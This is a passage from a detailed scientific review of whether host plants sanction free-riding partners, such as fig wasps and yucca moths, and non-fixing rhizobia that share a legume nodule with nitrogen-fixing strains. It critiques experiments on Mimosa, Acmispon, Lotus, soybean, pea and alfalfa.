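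Sun and Wang tested larger mixed groups. They put nine foundresses into each fig and varied how many carried pollen, from none to all nine, with more than 20 figs per treatment. Every fig ripened, and the number of galls was about the same across treatments. But the proportion of galls that produced an adult wasp rose with the proportion of pollen carriers.

This result could come from a tree that feeds each fig according to how well its occupants have pollinated it, but a tree that sanctioned single flowers would produce the same totals. Suppose 90% of the carriers' larvae survive and 30% of the others' do, regardless of which wasps share the fig. If every mother makes the same number of galls, survival in the fig would be 30% with no carriers, 60% when half the mothers are carriers, and 90% when all of them are. Sun and Wang did not match offspring to mothers, so their result shows that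 more larvae survive when there are more pollinators, but not whose larvae they are.

*The evolution of parasitism from mutualism in wasps pollinating the fig* (2021) compares two closely related wasps on *Ficus microcarpa* in Yunnan, China, one of which has stopped pollinating. The non-pollinator had higher fitness than the pollinator both when they shared a fig and when they were in separate figs, so free-riding on a companion cannot fully explain its advantage. Yet an earlier experiment on the same fig species, which Jandér, Dafoe and Herre cite, found that ordinary pollinators lost about half their offspring when they carried no pollen. The non-pollinating species may have evolved a way around the sanction, or it may be a better competitor for other reasons. Comparing two species cannot separate these possibilities, so experimentally depriving pollinators of pollen remains the better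 test of how the tree responds.

### Moths that share a flower

Yuccas in the Americas and *Glochidion* trees and shrubs in Asia depend on moths that pollinate their flowers and lay eggs in them. The larvae eat some of the seeds. A moth can harm the plant by bringing too little pollen or by laying too many eggs.

Yuccas and *Glochidion* both respond by dropping flowers or young fruits. Jandér and colleagues cite Pellmyr and Huth (1994) for yuccas and Goto and colleagues (2010) for *Glochidion* as evidence that the plants selectively drop the flowers or fruits that moths have overexploited. According to Jandér and Herre, yuccas also tend to drop poorly pollinated ones. In both plants, more than one moth commonly lays eggs in the same flower.

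Here the module is the flower, and shedding it kills every larva inside. A moth that laid only a few eggs therefore loses them along with those of a moth that laid many. We can infer this from how the sanction works, but not how often it happens. Ten eggs in a flower could all come from one moth, or from five moths that laid two each. To measure the losses of restrained moths, researchers would have to identify the mothers of the eggs in both shed and retained flowers, as Jandér and colleagues did for wasps in figs.

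Some loss of this kind may be unavoidable for the sanction to work. Suppose half the moths lay two eggs in a flower and half lay six, two moths visit each flower at random, and every larva in a retained flower survives. If the plant sheds flowers with more than ten eggs, it sheds only those visited by two six-egg moths. The six-egg moths lose half their offspring but still average three survivors per flower, compared with two for the two-egg moths. If the plant sheds flowers with more than seven eggs, it also sheds those visited by one moth of each type. The six-egg moths then have no survivors, and the two-egg moths average one. In this example, the plant can favour the two-egg moths only by killing some of their offspring.

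Some moths no longer pollinate. *Multiple Coexisting Species and the First Known Case of a Cheater* describes one, *Epicephala impolliniferens*, which lives on a species of *Glochidion*. Its closest relatives pollinate, and its position in the family tree indicates that its ancestors did too, before it lost both the habit and the fine hairs on its proboscis. If its larvae need seeds, as those of its relatives do, it presumably depends on flowers that other moths have pollinated. The family tree cannot show whether it lays eggs in the same flowers as the pollinators, or what happens to their larvae if it does.

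## Shared nodules where the working bacteria can still reproduce

In the one fig species where researchers traced offspring to their mothers, the tree treated each fig as a unit. A legume could act on a smaller unit, the single cell, because it houses rhizobia inside its own cells. Killing or starving a cell harms a strain most when the bacteroids inside could have gone back to living in the soil. According to Underwood and colleagues, earlier studies of mixed nodules all used hosts whose bacteroids can do this: soybean, *Lotus japonicus*, *Mimosa pudica* and *Acmispon strigosus*, a small annual legume from the American Southwest.

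### How a plant could assign credit inside a nodule

In thin slices of mixed *Mimosa* nodules, Daubech and Remigi found only one strain in each plant cell, and the cells containing each strain were grouped in a separate sector. A within-module sanction could therefore work by cutting off one sector, even though both sectors receive food through the same root.

Each infected cell could respond to the ammonia from its own bacteroids, so the plant would not need to compare the sectors. A cell that received no ammonia could stop supplying carbon compounds, attack the bacteroids or begin to break down early. Plant cells can kill bacteria they have taken in. Daubech and Remigi cite recent work on *Medicago truncatula*, a relative of alfalfa, in which plant peptides kill particular bacterial genotypes inside the cells. That work does not show that a lack of nitrogen triggers the killing.

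Nutrients leaking between cells could defeat such a system. They move between infected and uninfected cells through transporters and by diffusion in the cell walls. If nitrogen from the Fix+ sector spread into the Fix− sector, the cells there might have enough nitrogen even though their own bacteroids supplied none. A plant that responded to the amount of nitrogen in each cell would then fail to sanction the free-rider, but one that responded to the flow of nitrogen from the bacteroids would still sanction it. Some sanctions are also too coarse to target one sector of a nodule. Letting less oxygen into the nodule, the likely mechanism in the soybean experiment with argon, would probably harm both sectors.

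### Eighty to one in *Mimosa*

The *Mimosa* experiment used *Cupriavidus taiwanensis*, a rhizobium in which about 20% of the bacteroids recovered from nodules can resume growth. Daubech and Remigi deleted the *nifH* gene to make a Fix− strain, which they labelled red, and labelled the Fix+ strain green. They gave plants equal numbers of each strain, crushed individual nodules at different ages, spread the contents on plates and counted the colonies of each colour.

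At 14 days, mixed nodules contained similar numbers of the two strains. At 35 days, they contained on average about 80 times as many Fix+ as Fix− bacteria. The Fix− strain also fell behind in nodules with only one strain, where the difference became significant at 21 days and reached 28-fold on average. Sharing a nodule with the Fix+ strain therefore gave the Fix− strain no visible protection. The larger deficit in shared nodules may not be due to sharing, because those nodules came from plants that received far more bacteria and grew on plates instead of in tubes.

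The team stained slices of nodules with propidium iodide, which colours dead cells red, to see where the Fix− bacteria were dying. They examined about a dozen nodules at each of six ages. In nodules with only the Fix− strain, bacteroids began to die between days 16 and 21, and by day 35 all those in the nitrogen-fixing zone were dead. Bacteroids in Fix+ nodules stayed alive throughout. In mixed nodules, both strains were alive at 14 days, and only the Fix− bacteroids were dead at 35 days. The result was the same whichever strain carried the green label, so the label did not cause the deaths.

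The timing also fits a response to missing nitrogen. The deaths began at about the age when the nitrogen-fixing enzyme was fully active in Fix+ nodules, by which time the two strains clearly differed in how much nitrogen they supplied.

A strain is unlikely to benefit from free-riding when the deficit is this large. Suppose a strain that stopped fixing nitrogen could double its reproduction with the resources it saved, and the plant sanctioned it as severely as the *nifH* mutant. It would still leave only one descendant for every 40 left by its companion.

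### Rare fixers over repeated cycles

Daubech and Remigi next asked whether a few nitrogen-fixing bacteria could take over a population of non-fixers. In their simulation, a pool of plants forms nodules, all the bacteria in those nodules are mixed, and the mixture infects the next pool of plants.

Each day, the simulation draws the number of new nodules on a plant at random. The average is

*λ* = 0.44 − 0.03*n* − 0.006(*t* − 2),

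where *n* is the number of Fix+ nodules already on the plant and *t* is the number of days since infection. The last term applies only after the lag of two days, and *λ* cannot fall below zero. The term with *n* reflects something the team saw in real plants. Plants with enough nitrogen stopped adding nodules after about 20 days, while starved plants kept adding them for the full 42 days of the count. A starved plant thus gives a rare fixer more chances to found a nodule.

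The bacteria in each nodule then multiply according to

*X*(*t* + 1) = (*r* − *c* − *s*) *X*(*t*) (1 − *X*(*t*)/*K*),

where *X* is the number of bacteria, *K* is the nodule's capacity of 140 million, *r* is a growth rate of 1.95, *c* is the net cost of fixing nitrogen and *s* is the sanction. For Fix− bacteria in nodules more than 17 days old, *s* is 1.65. In all other cases it is zero. The sanction therefore cuts the growth factor of a Fix− population from 1.95 to 0.30 a day, so the population shrinks by at least 70% daily.

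The researchers started with 1% Fix+ bacteria and ran four 42-day cycles with 20 plants in each. Fixers died out in 11 of 100 runs and ended up as more than 85% of the population in the other 89. With most cycle lengths, the first cycle determined the outcome, because a strain that founds no nodule leaves no descendants. If 20 plants form 200 nodules in total, for example, the chance that none contains a fixer is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Using more plants makes this less likely. Longer cycles also help fixers, because the plants form more nodules and the sanction has more time to act. With 14-day cycles, which end before the sanction begins, the outcome was mostly due to chance.

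An experiment with real plants gave similar results. The team gave each of 20 plants 5,000 Fix+ and 500,000 Fix− bacteria, let nodules grow for 35 days, then crushed the nodules and used them to infect the next set of plants. After four cycles, almost all the bacteria were Fix+. With 21-day cycles, Fix+ bacteria increased more slowly.

However, neither the simulation nor this experiment provides much evidence about shared nodules. The simulation treats each nodule as a single population with one growth rate, so it includes no mixed nodules. The real plants would have had very few. About 3% of nodules were mixed when the strains were equally common at a similar dose. Given that rate, Westhoek and colleagues' formula predicts about one mixed nodule in 800 at a ratio of 1:100. The fixers won because their nodules produced more bacteria than other nodules did. The evidence for a within-module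 sanction in *Mimosa* comes only from the counts and stains of mixed nodules.

Setting *c* to zero also limits the simulation. The team did so because the Fix− strain had no advantage at 14 days. Denison, who reviewed the paper, objected that the *nifH* mutant probably has no way to use the resources it saves to produce more offspring. He thought the result applies to non-fixers with this limitation, and that the more realistic rival is a strain that fixes half as much nitrogen and uses the resources it saves to reproduce. He still judged the sanctions severe enough to outweigh any likely gain from doing this, provided that partial fixing triggers them. Daubech and Remigi agreed that they had no evidence of the mutant putting more resources into itself.

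### Dying cells in *Acmispon* and *Lotus*

Regus and colleagues (2017), in *Cell autonomous sanctions in legumes target ineffective rhizobia in nodules with mixed infections*, looked for similar deaths in two other legumes. They gave *Acmispon strigosus* natural strains that fix different amounts of nitrogen, and they gave *Lotus japonicus* nearly identical strains that differ only in whether they fix it. Nodules normally break down at the end of their lives. In both hosts, cells with ineffective bacteria went through this process early.

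The microscope showed several signs of programmed cell death, an orderly process in which a cell destroys itself. The vacuole, the large fluid-filled sac inside a plant cell, had collapsed. The membranes around the bacteroids had ruptured, spilling them into the cell fluid. In plants that received a mixture of strains, only the cells with ineffective rhizobia showed these signs.

Mixed nodules suit this comparison because both sectors are in the same nodule, so differences in nodule age or plant health cannot explain why only one sector dies. Microscopy can therefore show convincingly where the damage occurs and when it starts.

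Cell death seen under the microscope is weak evidence about reproduction. In *Mimosa* nodules that held only the Fix− strain, every bacteroid in the fixing zone was dead at 35 days, yet about 5 million living bacteria grew from each nodule. Daubech and Remigi think these came from the infection threads and from the zone where bacteria are still entering plant cells. The stained slices alone might have suggested that the strain left no descendants. A burst plant cell is also ambiguous in a host whose bacteroids can reproduce, because an early breakdown could release living bacteria as well as dead ones. Regus and colleagues did see signs under the microscope that fewer ineffective bacteria survived, but measuring the reduction requires a count of living cells.

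*Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti dependent on symbiotic nitrogen fixation* (Quides, Stomackin and colleagues, 2017) reports such counts for a normal strain, a mutant that fixes no nitrogen and another that fixes less than normal. When each plant received one strain, nodules with the normal strain contained more living bacteria than those with the non-fixing mutant at six and eight weeks in a growth chamber and at seven weeks in a greenhouse. The difference was not significant at four weeks in the greenhouse, which again suggests that the response takes time.

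The counts provide less evidence about mixed nodules, because only 19 of the 97 nodules from plants given two strains contained both. In one treatment, the normal strain made up 29% of the bacteria that the plants received and 84% of those in the nodules seven weeks later, a significant rise. But only two of the twelve nodules in that treatment were mixed, so most of the rise could have come from nodules that contained only the normal strain. Quides and colleagues also found that strain in more nodules than its share of the inoculum would predict, and they suggest that the plants abort some nodules with poor strains early. In a treatment where the non-fixing mutant outnumbered the normal strain by 19 to 1, the normal strain had almost vanished from the nodules at four weeks.

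### Four plant lines and nine pairs of strains

The largest experiment on this question used natural strains. In *Host control by Acmispon strigosus constrains fitness gains of ineffective Bradyrhizobium symbionts*, Wendlandt, Avelar-Barragan and colleagues (2024) combined three effective strains and three ineffective ones into nine pairs. They gave each pair, in equal parts, to four lines of *Acmispon* from different places in California. Six to nine weeks later, they picked 576 nodules, crushed them and grew the bacteria. They told the strains apart by antibiotic resistance, testing about 100 colonies per nodule, and obtained results from 478 nodules.

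If neither the plant nor competition made a difference, each strain would make up half of the bacteria. The table shows how large each strain's population grew when it was the plant's only strain, and what share of the bacteria the ineffective strains made up when they shared a plant with effective ones.

| Strain | Effect on plant growth | Bacteria per nodule when alone | Share beside an effective strain |
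|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 6.1 million | 2.8% |
| 187 | None | 660,000 | 1.1% |
| CW01 | Helps two of the four lines | 1.8 million | 7.7%, 17.5% or 74.5%, depending on the companion |
| 49 | Helps all lines | 4.5 million | – |
| CW09 | Helps all lines | 390,000 | – |
| 138 | Helps all lines | 63,000 | – |

Strain 2 is the most informative. It built up the largest population of any strain when it was alone, so it is not a weak grower inside nodules. Yet it fell to 2.8% when the plant also had an effective strain. The effective strain's presence somehow held it back, and a sanction would explain this well. When each strain was alone, effective strains had no advantage over ineffective ones. A plant with only ineffective bacteria may feed them for lack of anything better. If so, an experiment with one strain per plant would miss the sanction.

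Wendlandt and colleagues write in their abstract that ineffective strains always had lower relative fitness than beneficial ones, but CW01 made up 74.5% of the bacteria when paired with strain 138. The 95% confidence interval, 55% to 87%, lies entirely above half. If plants punished strains according to the nitrogen they receive, CW01 should also have done worse on the two plant lines it does not help. Instead, its share depended on the companion strain and did not differ significantly between plant lines. CW01 builds up nearly 30 times the population of strain 138 when each is alone, so it may simply be the stronger competitor.

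The true figures for CW01 could be higher. When the researchers retested some colonies, about half of those they had first identified as an effective strain now appeared to be CW01. They suspect that mutations had changed the colonies' resistance. If the first test missed CW01 at this rate in every pairing, CW01 would have made up more than half of the bacteria in all three.

The percentages also combine a strain's success at getting into nodules with its success inside shared ones. The data files published with the paper show that each plant's figure pools the colonies from up to four nodules, which the researchers picked at random without checking that they were mixed. An ineffective strain could reach 2.8% by making up a small part of every nodule, or by filling one nodule in 36 and being absent from the rest. In the first case, the plant or the companion strain would have held it back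 inside shared nodules, while in the second it would hardly ever have shared one. Strains 2 and 187 clearly do worse on plants that also have an effective strain, but the pooled figures cannot show how much of that loss happened within mixed nodules.

The choice of nodules may also have affected the result. The team took only nodules with no green or brown colouring, which is a sign of breakdown. If the plants had already shut down some nodules full of ineffective bacteria, those nodules would be missing from the sample and the ineffective strains would look rarer, although their absence would also be a result of sanctions.

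To find out whether ineffective strains harmed the plants, Wendlandt and colleagues divided the dry weight of each plant with two strains by that of a matched plant with only the effective one. Plants with strain 2 did no worse than plants with strain 187, although strain 2 was more than twice as common in the nodules. An ineffective strain's success therefore did no measurable harm to the plant, at least when the strain's share was between 1% and 3%. This range is too narrow to show that a much larger share would also be harmless.

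Adding an ineffective strain did sometimes reduce plant weight. In two of the four lines, plants with both kinds of strain weighed about as much on average as plants with the effective strain alone. But in the line from Bodega Bay, plants with strain 49 and an ineffective partner weighed 0.62 times as much as plants with strain 49 alone, and in the line from Griffith Park the corresponding ratio with CW09 was 0.61. Both confidence intervals lie below 1. Other combinations in the Bodega line gave ratios of about 1.5. The researchers attribute these differences to the effective strain, because it did not matter which ineffective strain was added.

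### Overlapping chemistry in soybean

The main evidence against within-module sanctions in this group of hosts comes from soybean. Agtuca, Stopka and colleagues (2020), in *Metabolomic profiling of wild-type and mutant soybean root nodules*, used a laser to vaporise small spots of nodule tissue and a mass spectrometer to identify the molecules released. They examined nodules containing a normal strain, a *nifH* mutant or both. The two sectors of a mixed nodule had similar, overlapping chemical profiles, whereas one might expect the profiles to differ if the plant treated the sectors differently.

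Underwood and colleagues cite the study by Agtuca and colleagues as finding no significant difference between cells with fixing bacteria and cells with non-fixing bacteria. That is a fair reading, and Agtuca and colleagues go further, calling their data inconsistent with the idea that sanctions act on single cells.

The method could detect the effects of a non-fixing strain. Nodules with only the *nifH* mutant contained more jasmonic acid, a plant hormone involved in defence, and showed signs of nitrogen shortage. *Metabolomic Profiling of Bradyrhizobium diazoefficiens-Induced Root Nodules* likewise reports signs of nitrogen limitation in soybean nodules that held only non-fixing mutants. The lack of a clear contrast in mixed nodules is therefore informative. One plausible explanation is that nitrogen from the Fix+ sector reaches the Fix− sector and relieves the shortage there, so the plant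 cells around the free-rider have no shortage to respond to.

However, similar chemistry does not prove that the two strains reproduce equally. A plant could kill bacteroids without greatly changing the molecules this method detects, or it could start killing them only after the researchers took their samples. In *Mimosa*, counts at 14 days would have suggested that the plant treats the strains alike. Counts of living bacteria from both sectors at several ages would make the soybean result much stronger.

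If soybean lacks a within-module sanction, then whether a legume's bacteroids can reproduce does not by itself predict whether it has one. The disagreement may reflect a real difference between hosts, or it may come from the methods, because Agtuca and colleagues measured chemistry while the studies of *Mimosa*, *Acmispon* and *Lotus* looked for cell death.

### Unfit or punished

A strain may die out in its sector of a nodule because of the plant's response or because it cannot live there. The two causes would look the same under a microscope and in a count at a single age.

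General weakness is the easiest explanation to test. In culture, the labelled *Cupriavidus* strains competed equally well, and Quides and colleagues found no significant difference in doubling time between their three *Lotus* strains. In *Mimosa*, the Fix− strain also kept pace inside nodules for the first 14 days. These results suggest that the mutants are not generally weak. But rhizobia do not fix nitrogen in culture, so culture tests cannot reveal a weakness that appears only in a working bacteroid. Daubech and Remigi raise this possibility. A bacteroid's metabolism is devoted almost entirely to fixing nitrogen, and that state might kill a bacterium that lacks a working nitrogen-fixing enzyme, even if the plant did nothing.

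Wenying Shou, who edited and reviewed the *Mimosa* paper, proposed another explanation, known as partner fidelity feedback. A plant cell with non-fixing bacteria may run short of nitrogen and decline, and its bacteria decline with it. The plant does not need to detect the bacteria or target them for punishment. Daubech and Remigi doubted that a nodule cell is isolated enough to starve on its own, since the plant sends it carbon and its neighbours exchange nutrients with it, but they accepted that their data could not rule the idea out.

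Adding fertiliser partly tests whether non-fixing bacteroids die simply because they lack a working enzyme. If so, they should also die in fertilised plants, but *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* reports that *Lotus* plants with added nitrogen did not discriminate between fixing and non-fixing strains. However, the fertilised plants made tiny nodules with few bacteria of either kind, so any difference would have been harder to detect. The test also cannot distinguish punishment from local starvation, since added nitrogen would feed a starving cell and could equally switch off a response to missing nitrogen.

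The cause of death makes little difference to whether a strain that fixes no nitrogen spreads, but it matters more for a strain that fixes some. A bacterium with a slow but working enzyme would avoid any death caused by lacking one, and a plant cell that receives half the usual nitrogen might not starve. Only a plant that responds to the amount of nitrogen delivered would limit the spread of such a strain. Quides and colleagues paired their partial fixer with the normal strain, but only 11 nodules contained both, and the partial fixer's share of the bacteria on those plants did not differ significantly from its share of the inoculum.

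## Shared nodules where the working bacteria cannot reproduce

Bacteroids in pea and alfalfa cannot reproduce, so a strain's descendants come from the undifferentiated bacteria in the same nodule. A plant could kill every cell that contains a free-rider's bacteroids without reducing the free-rider's number of offspring, unless the sanction also harmed those undifferentiated bacteria.

### Workers without descendants

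The plant makes the bacteroids sterile. *The regulation of the legume symbiosis with nitrogen-fixing bacteria* (Underwood, 2025) describes how pea cells take in rhizobia and expose them to small proteins called NCR peptides. The bacteria swell, copy their DNA repeatedly without dividing and take on a Y shape. They fix nitrogen in this form until the nodule breaks down and they die. Other bacteria stay in the infection threads or near the nodule's growing tip, keep their ordinary shape and can still divide.

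When Denison proposed the sanctions hypothesis in 2000, he concluded that sanctions on single cells are not a feasible defence in hosts like pea, according to Underwood and colleagues. Such sanctions harm the bacteroids inside the cells, but in a shared nodule the free-rider's undifferentiated bacteria would survive, and the plant would keep feeding the nodule because the other strain supplies nitrogen. Killing bacteroids could even help the free-rider, since Underwood and colleagues suggest that undifferentiated bacteria may feed on dying bacteroids.

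The argument depends on how narrowly the sanction acts. Each strain in a shared nodule occupies its own sector. If the plant cut off a whole sector, including any infection threads running through it, it might starve both the working bacteria and those that can still reproduce.

A sanction against the whole nodule also affects the bacteria that can reproduce, because they and the non-reproductive bacteroids both depend on what the plant sends into the nodule. Oono, Anderson and Denison (2011), in *Failure to fix nitrogen by non-reproductive symbiotic rhizobia triggers host sanctions*, found that when the bacteroids failed to fix nitrogen, the host's response lowered the fitness of their reproductive relatives.

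In peas, the plant's response takes weeks to reduce the number of undifferentiated bacteria, the bacteroids' relatives that can still reproduce. The plant cuts the carbon supply to a poor nodule about 20 days after infection. By day 28, Underwood and colleagues found fewer bacteroids in these nodules. The undifferentiated bacteria had shrunk, a known effect of starvation, but were no fewer. The inside of the nodule looked normal until day 35, when the infected cells had lost their round shape, and the number of living bacteria had collapsed by day 56. Nodules with the Fix− strain held more undifferentiated bacteria at day 28 than nodules with the Fix+ strain, so a count at that age would make the free-rider appear more successful even when it is alone in a nodule.

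### How peas judge a mediocre nodule

A nodule shared by a Fix+ and a Fix− strain should deliver an amount of nitrogen between what each would deliver alone. How well the Fix− strain does then depends on how the plant treats such an intermediate nodule, which depends on the plant's other nodules.

In *Conditional sanctioning in a legume–Rhizobium mutualism*, Westhoek, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that whether peas sanction a strain depends on which other strain they host, a response called conditional sanctioning. They used an intermediate strain that fixes nitrogen at 30% to 50% of the normal rate, depending on the measurement. When peas also had the Fix+ strain, which fixes nitrogen normally, nodules with the intermediate strain received less carbon and stayed small. They also turned white because they lost the pink protein that carries oxygen to the bacteria. When peas instead had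 the Fix− strain, which fixes none, they supported the intermediate strain. A plant that punished every nodule below a fixed output would have treated the intermediate strain the same way in both cases. Sanctioning cannot begin for the first few days because the bacteria are not yet supplying nitrogen, as Annet Westhoek, who jointly led the work, explained in the University of Oxford's *Pea plants make smart investment decisions* (2021).

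The plant makes this comparison across its whole root system. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, divided each plant's roots between two pots. Nodules with the intermediate strain were equally small whether the Fix+ strain was in the same pot or only in the other one. The researchers also varied the ratio of the two strains from 1:9 to 9:1. As the intermediate strain occupied more of the nodules, those nodules grew larger, though they never quite reached the size of Fix+ nodules. A plant with few Fix+ nodules apparently has to keep supplying the intermediate ones.

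Peas can also detect fairly small differences in nitrogen fixation. Underwood and Poole tested another mutant, which fixes nitrogen at about 67% of the normal rate. Its nodules were smaller than usual when the plant also had the Fix+ strain, but not when the plant also had the intermediate strain, which they measured at 43%.

How the plant does this is less clear. It might compare nodules directly, or it might support any nodule whose output exceeds a threshold that rises with the plant's overall nitrogen supply. Underwood and Poole also consider a simpler explanation, in which a nodule that fixes more nitrogen uses more carbon and therefore draws more in. They doubt this, partly because it would also reward a strain that used a lot of carbon to multiply and fixed nothing.

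Other legumes also seem to adjust the penalty to how much nitrogen a nodule fixes. Denison and colleagues found that soybean imposed partial sanctions on nodules with intermediate fixation, the level they expected from mixed nodules. In *Lotus*, Quides and colleagues found more living bacteria per nodule on plants that had grown larger with their strain's help, though plant size explained only 18% of the variation at six weeks. A plant should therefore impose an intermediate penalty on a shared nodule if it has better nodules elsewhere, and perhaps no penalty if it does not.

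### A hidden non-fixer in alfalfa

Checcucci and other researchers proposed in *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* that a nitrogen-fixing strain can hide a non-fixing one from the plant. They spread 10 million bacteria over the roots of alfalfa seedlings, using two of three strains at a time. One natural strain and one laboratory strain fix nitrogen, while a second natural strain, AK83, forms nodules but fixes none. AK83 lacks a large set of genes and carries an extra plasmid with functions that may block fixation. Between 27% and 100% of the nodules they tested contained both strains.

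The researchers measured nitrogen fixation by exposing the plants to acetylene, which the nitrogen-fixing enzyme turns into ethylene. Plants with AK83 and a fixing strain produced about as much ethylene as plants with the fixing strain alone. The researchers suggest that the fixing strain's nitrogen masks AK83's failure, so the plant does not sanction the nodule.

This is weak evidence for masking. Each treatment had only three or four samples, so the test could have missed a considerable drop in fixation. The results are also totals per plant, and a plant can make up for a few poor nodules with many good ones.

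AK83's numbers inside shared nodules are more informative. The researchers calculated a competition index,

CI = log [(*A* recovered/*B* recovered)/(*A* inoculated/*B* inoculated)],

where *A* and *B* are the numbers of each strain. If the plants received equal numbers and a nodule contained 1,000 AK83 cells and 100,000 cells of the other strain, AK83's index would be −2. AK83 was usually the rarer strain, but in some nodules it outnumbered its companion.

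The researchers counted the bacteria by growing colonies and by measuring copies of each strain's DNA. DNA counts were usually 10 to 100 times higher than colony counts, perhaps because bacteroids contain several copies of their DNA and cannot form colonies. But for AK83 in nodules shared with one of the fixing strains, the colonies outnumbered the DNA copies. The researchers suggest that the plant turned fewer AK83 cells into bacteroids, so a larger share of them could still reproduce. But every living cell contains at least one copy of its DNA, so a colony count above the DNA count must partly reflect measurement error.

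AK83 might also resist turning into bacteroids, because it has a gene similar to one whose product breaks down some NCR peptides, the proteins that cause this change. In this variety of alfalfa, though, AK83 did form Y-shaped bacteroids, even on plants that also had a fixing strain.

Masking also matters only if the plant would otherwise sanction the nodule. Checcucci's team cite experiments on *Medicago truncatula*, a close relative of alfalfa, that found no support for sanctions against single nodules. However, *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* reports that this plant represses symbiotic functions and activates defences against rhizobia that fix no nitrogen. In alfalfa, Brar, Bilodeau and colleagues (2025), cited by Underwood and Poole, report that non-fixing rhizobia can escape sanctions and grow as parasites. Checcucci's team measured fixation at four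 weeks, and if alfalfa sanctions nodules as slowly as pea does, bacterial counts at that age would be too early to show which bacteria survive.

### Equal numbers of bacteroids in pea

Underwood and colleagues used the Fix+ strain and its Fix− *nifH* mutant to avoid comparing unrelated strains. They gave peas equal numbers of both, collected 21 mixed nodules from seven plants after 28 days and counted the bacteria with a flow cytometer. If peas sanctioned individual cells, the Fix− strain should have had fewer bacteroids and smaller undifferentiated bacteria than the Fix+ strain. Neither difference was significant. The table gives these results and comparisons between shared and single-strain nodules.

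| Measure at 28 days | Fix− compared with Fix+ in the same nodule | Shared nodule compared with a Fix+ nodule | Shared nodule compared with a Fix− nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bacteroids | No significant difference | Fewer | More |
| Size of undifferentiated bacteria | No significant difference | Smaller | No significant difference |
| Number of undifferentiated bacteria | More | No significant difference | Fewer |

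Microscope images from day 35 also showed no difference between the strains. The cells of both strains were round and intact in some shared nodules, while in others they had lost their shape and some had burst. In *Mimosa*, *Acmispon* and *Lotus*, by contrast, only the cells with ineffective bacteria died.

Underwood and colleagues conclude that peas sanction shared nodules as a whole, at a level between those for nodules containing either strain alone. The comparison with Fix− nodules supports this well, because shared nodules had more bacteroids. The comparison with Fix+ nodules is less reliable, because the team sampled the five largest single-strain nodules of each type on a plant but shared nodules of every size. Some shared nodules may therefore have had fewer bacteroids because they were younger. Their undifferentiated bacteria were also smaller, which does suggest starvation, as do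 the burst cells in some of the shared nodules.

Of these results, the free-rider's larger number of undifferentiated bacteria matters most for its reproduction. Colour could have affected this count, because the Fix− strain was always green and the Fix+ strain always red in these nodules, and the cytometer used a different brightness threshold for each colour. But an earlier study of single-strain nodules also found more living bacteria in those with the Fix− strain, so the effect is probably real. Underwood and colleagues suggest that a plant cell that has begun fixing nitrogen might slow the division of nearby bacteria or the branching of the infection threads.

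### More space for the fixing strain

*Managing Friends and Foes* reached the opposite conclusion about sanctions inside pea nodules. The study measured the area filled by each strain, one marked red and the other green, in 1,040 mixed nodules from 72 plants about six weeks after the bacteria were added. On plants without aphids, the Fix+ strain filled 39% more area than the Fix− strain, or about 58% of the space the two strains occupied. The Fix+ strain was red in half of the plants and green in the other half, so a difference in brightness between the colours should not have favoured either strain overall.

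The advantage was much greater between nodules. On plants that received both strains, nodules with only the Fix+ strain were about twice the size of nodules with only the Fix− strain, while on plants that received only one strain, the difference was 21%. This is consistent with conditional sanctioning, since peas treated the poor strain worse when they had a better one.

The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether defence against insects interferes with sanctions. Four weeks after adding the bacteria, they put five or seven aphids on some of the plants for three days. Some of the aphids carried a plant virus. Two weeks later, the two strains filled similar areas in the shared nodules of plants exposed to aphids, with or without the virus. Fix+ nodules were still larger than Fix− nodules on these plants, so the attack affected only the difference between the strains within shared nodules.

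Among 20 plants exposed to virus-carrying aphids, those in which the Fix+ strain had a larger advantage inside shared nodules also had more virus. The researchers suggest that peas cannot fully manage defence and sanctions at once. This is plausible because some hormones and genes have roles in both. But the result is only just significant (*p* = 0.046), and the researchers acknowledge that they measured both quantities without controlling either. A plant with strict sanctions may resist the virus poorly, or something else may affect both its sanctions and its resistance.

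Plants with the Fix− strain also accumulated more virus than plants with the Fix+ strain, even in a pea mutant that cannot form nodules. The mutation in this Fix− strain therefore affects more than nitrogen fixation, so the difference in area may not be due to fixation alone.

### Why the pea results differ

The two pea experiments used different mutants. *Managing Friends and Foes* used a strain without a working *dctA* gene, which rhizobia need to import malate and similar compounds, their main source of carbon in the nodule. Without this carbon, the strain fixes no nitrogen, and it may also grow less well than a neighbour that can import the carbon, even if the plant supplies both equally. Underwood's *nifH* mutant does not have this disadvantage because only its nitrogen-fixing enzyme is broken.

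The researchers point out that *dctA* mutants can live on other carbon compounds and reach densities in nodules similar to those of the normal strain. They also assume that the mutant takes up resources equally well whether or not the plant has another strain. If so, poor uptake alone cannot explain why the mutant's nodules were 20% smaller when the plant also had the Fix+ strain. There is no such comparison for shared nodules, where the two strains may compete directly for carbon. The aphid result does not settle whether poor uptake matters there, because aphids feed on plant sap and could reduce the supply of the compounds that only the Fix+ strain can import.

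Underwood and colleagues may also have counted bacteria too early. They counted after 28 days, and the aphids in *Managing Friends and Foes* arrived after 29. If a three-day attack could abolish the Fix+ strain's advantage, most of that advantage probably developed after the attack began. Otherwise, the free-rider must have caught up during the last two weeks. A count at 28 days might therefore have found no advantage even in those plants. However, Underwood's images show cells of both strains bursting at 35 days, when a sanction on single cells should have begun to affect the strains differently.

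With only 21 nodules, Underwood and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of this size. Westhoek and colleagues found that the fixing strain's apparent share of a mixed pea nodule ranged from 1% to 99%. If the share varies between nodules with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average of 21 nodules would have a standard error of about 5.5 points. A test would then distinguish a true average of 58% from 50% only about a third of the time. With the 343 mixed nodules from plants without aphids, the standard error would be little more than one point. Underwood's estimates for the number of bacteroids and the size of undifferentiated bacteria also appear to lean slightly towards the Fix+ strain.

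The larger number of undifferentiated Fix− bacteria was clearly significant, so small samples do not explain it. *Managing Friends and Foes* does not contradict this result, because the area of colour in a pea nodule mainly reflects plant cells packed with bacteroids. The Fix+ strain could fill more of the nodule while the Fix− strain had more cells able to reproduce.

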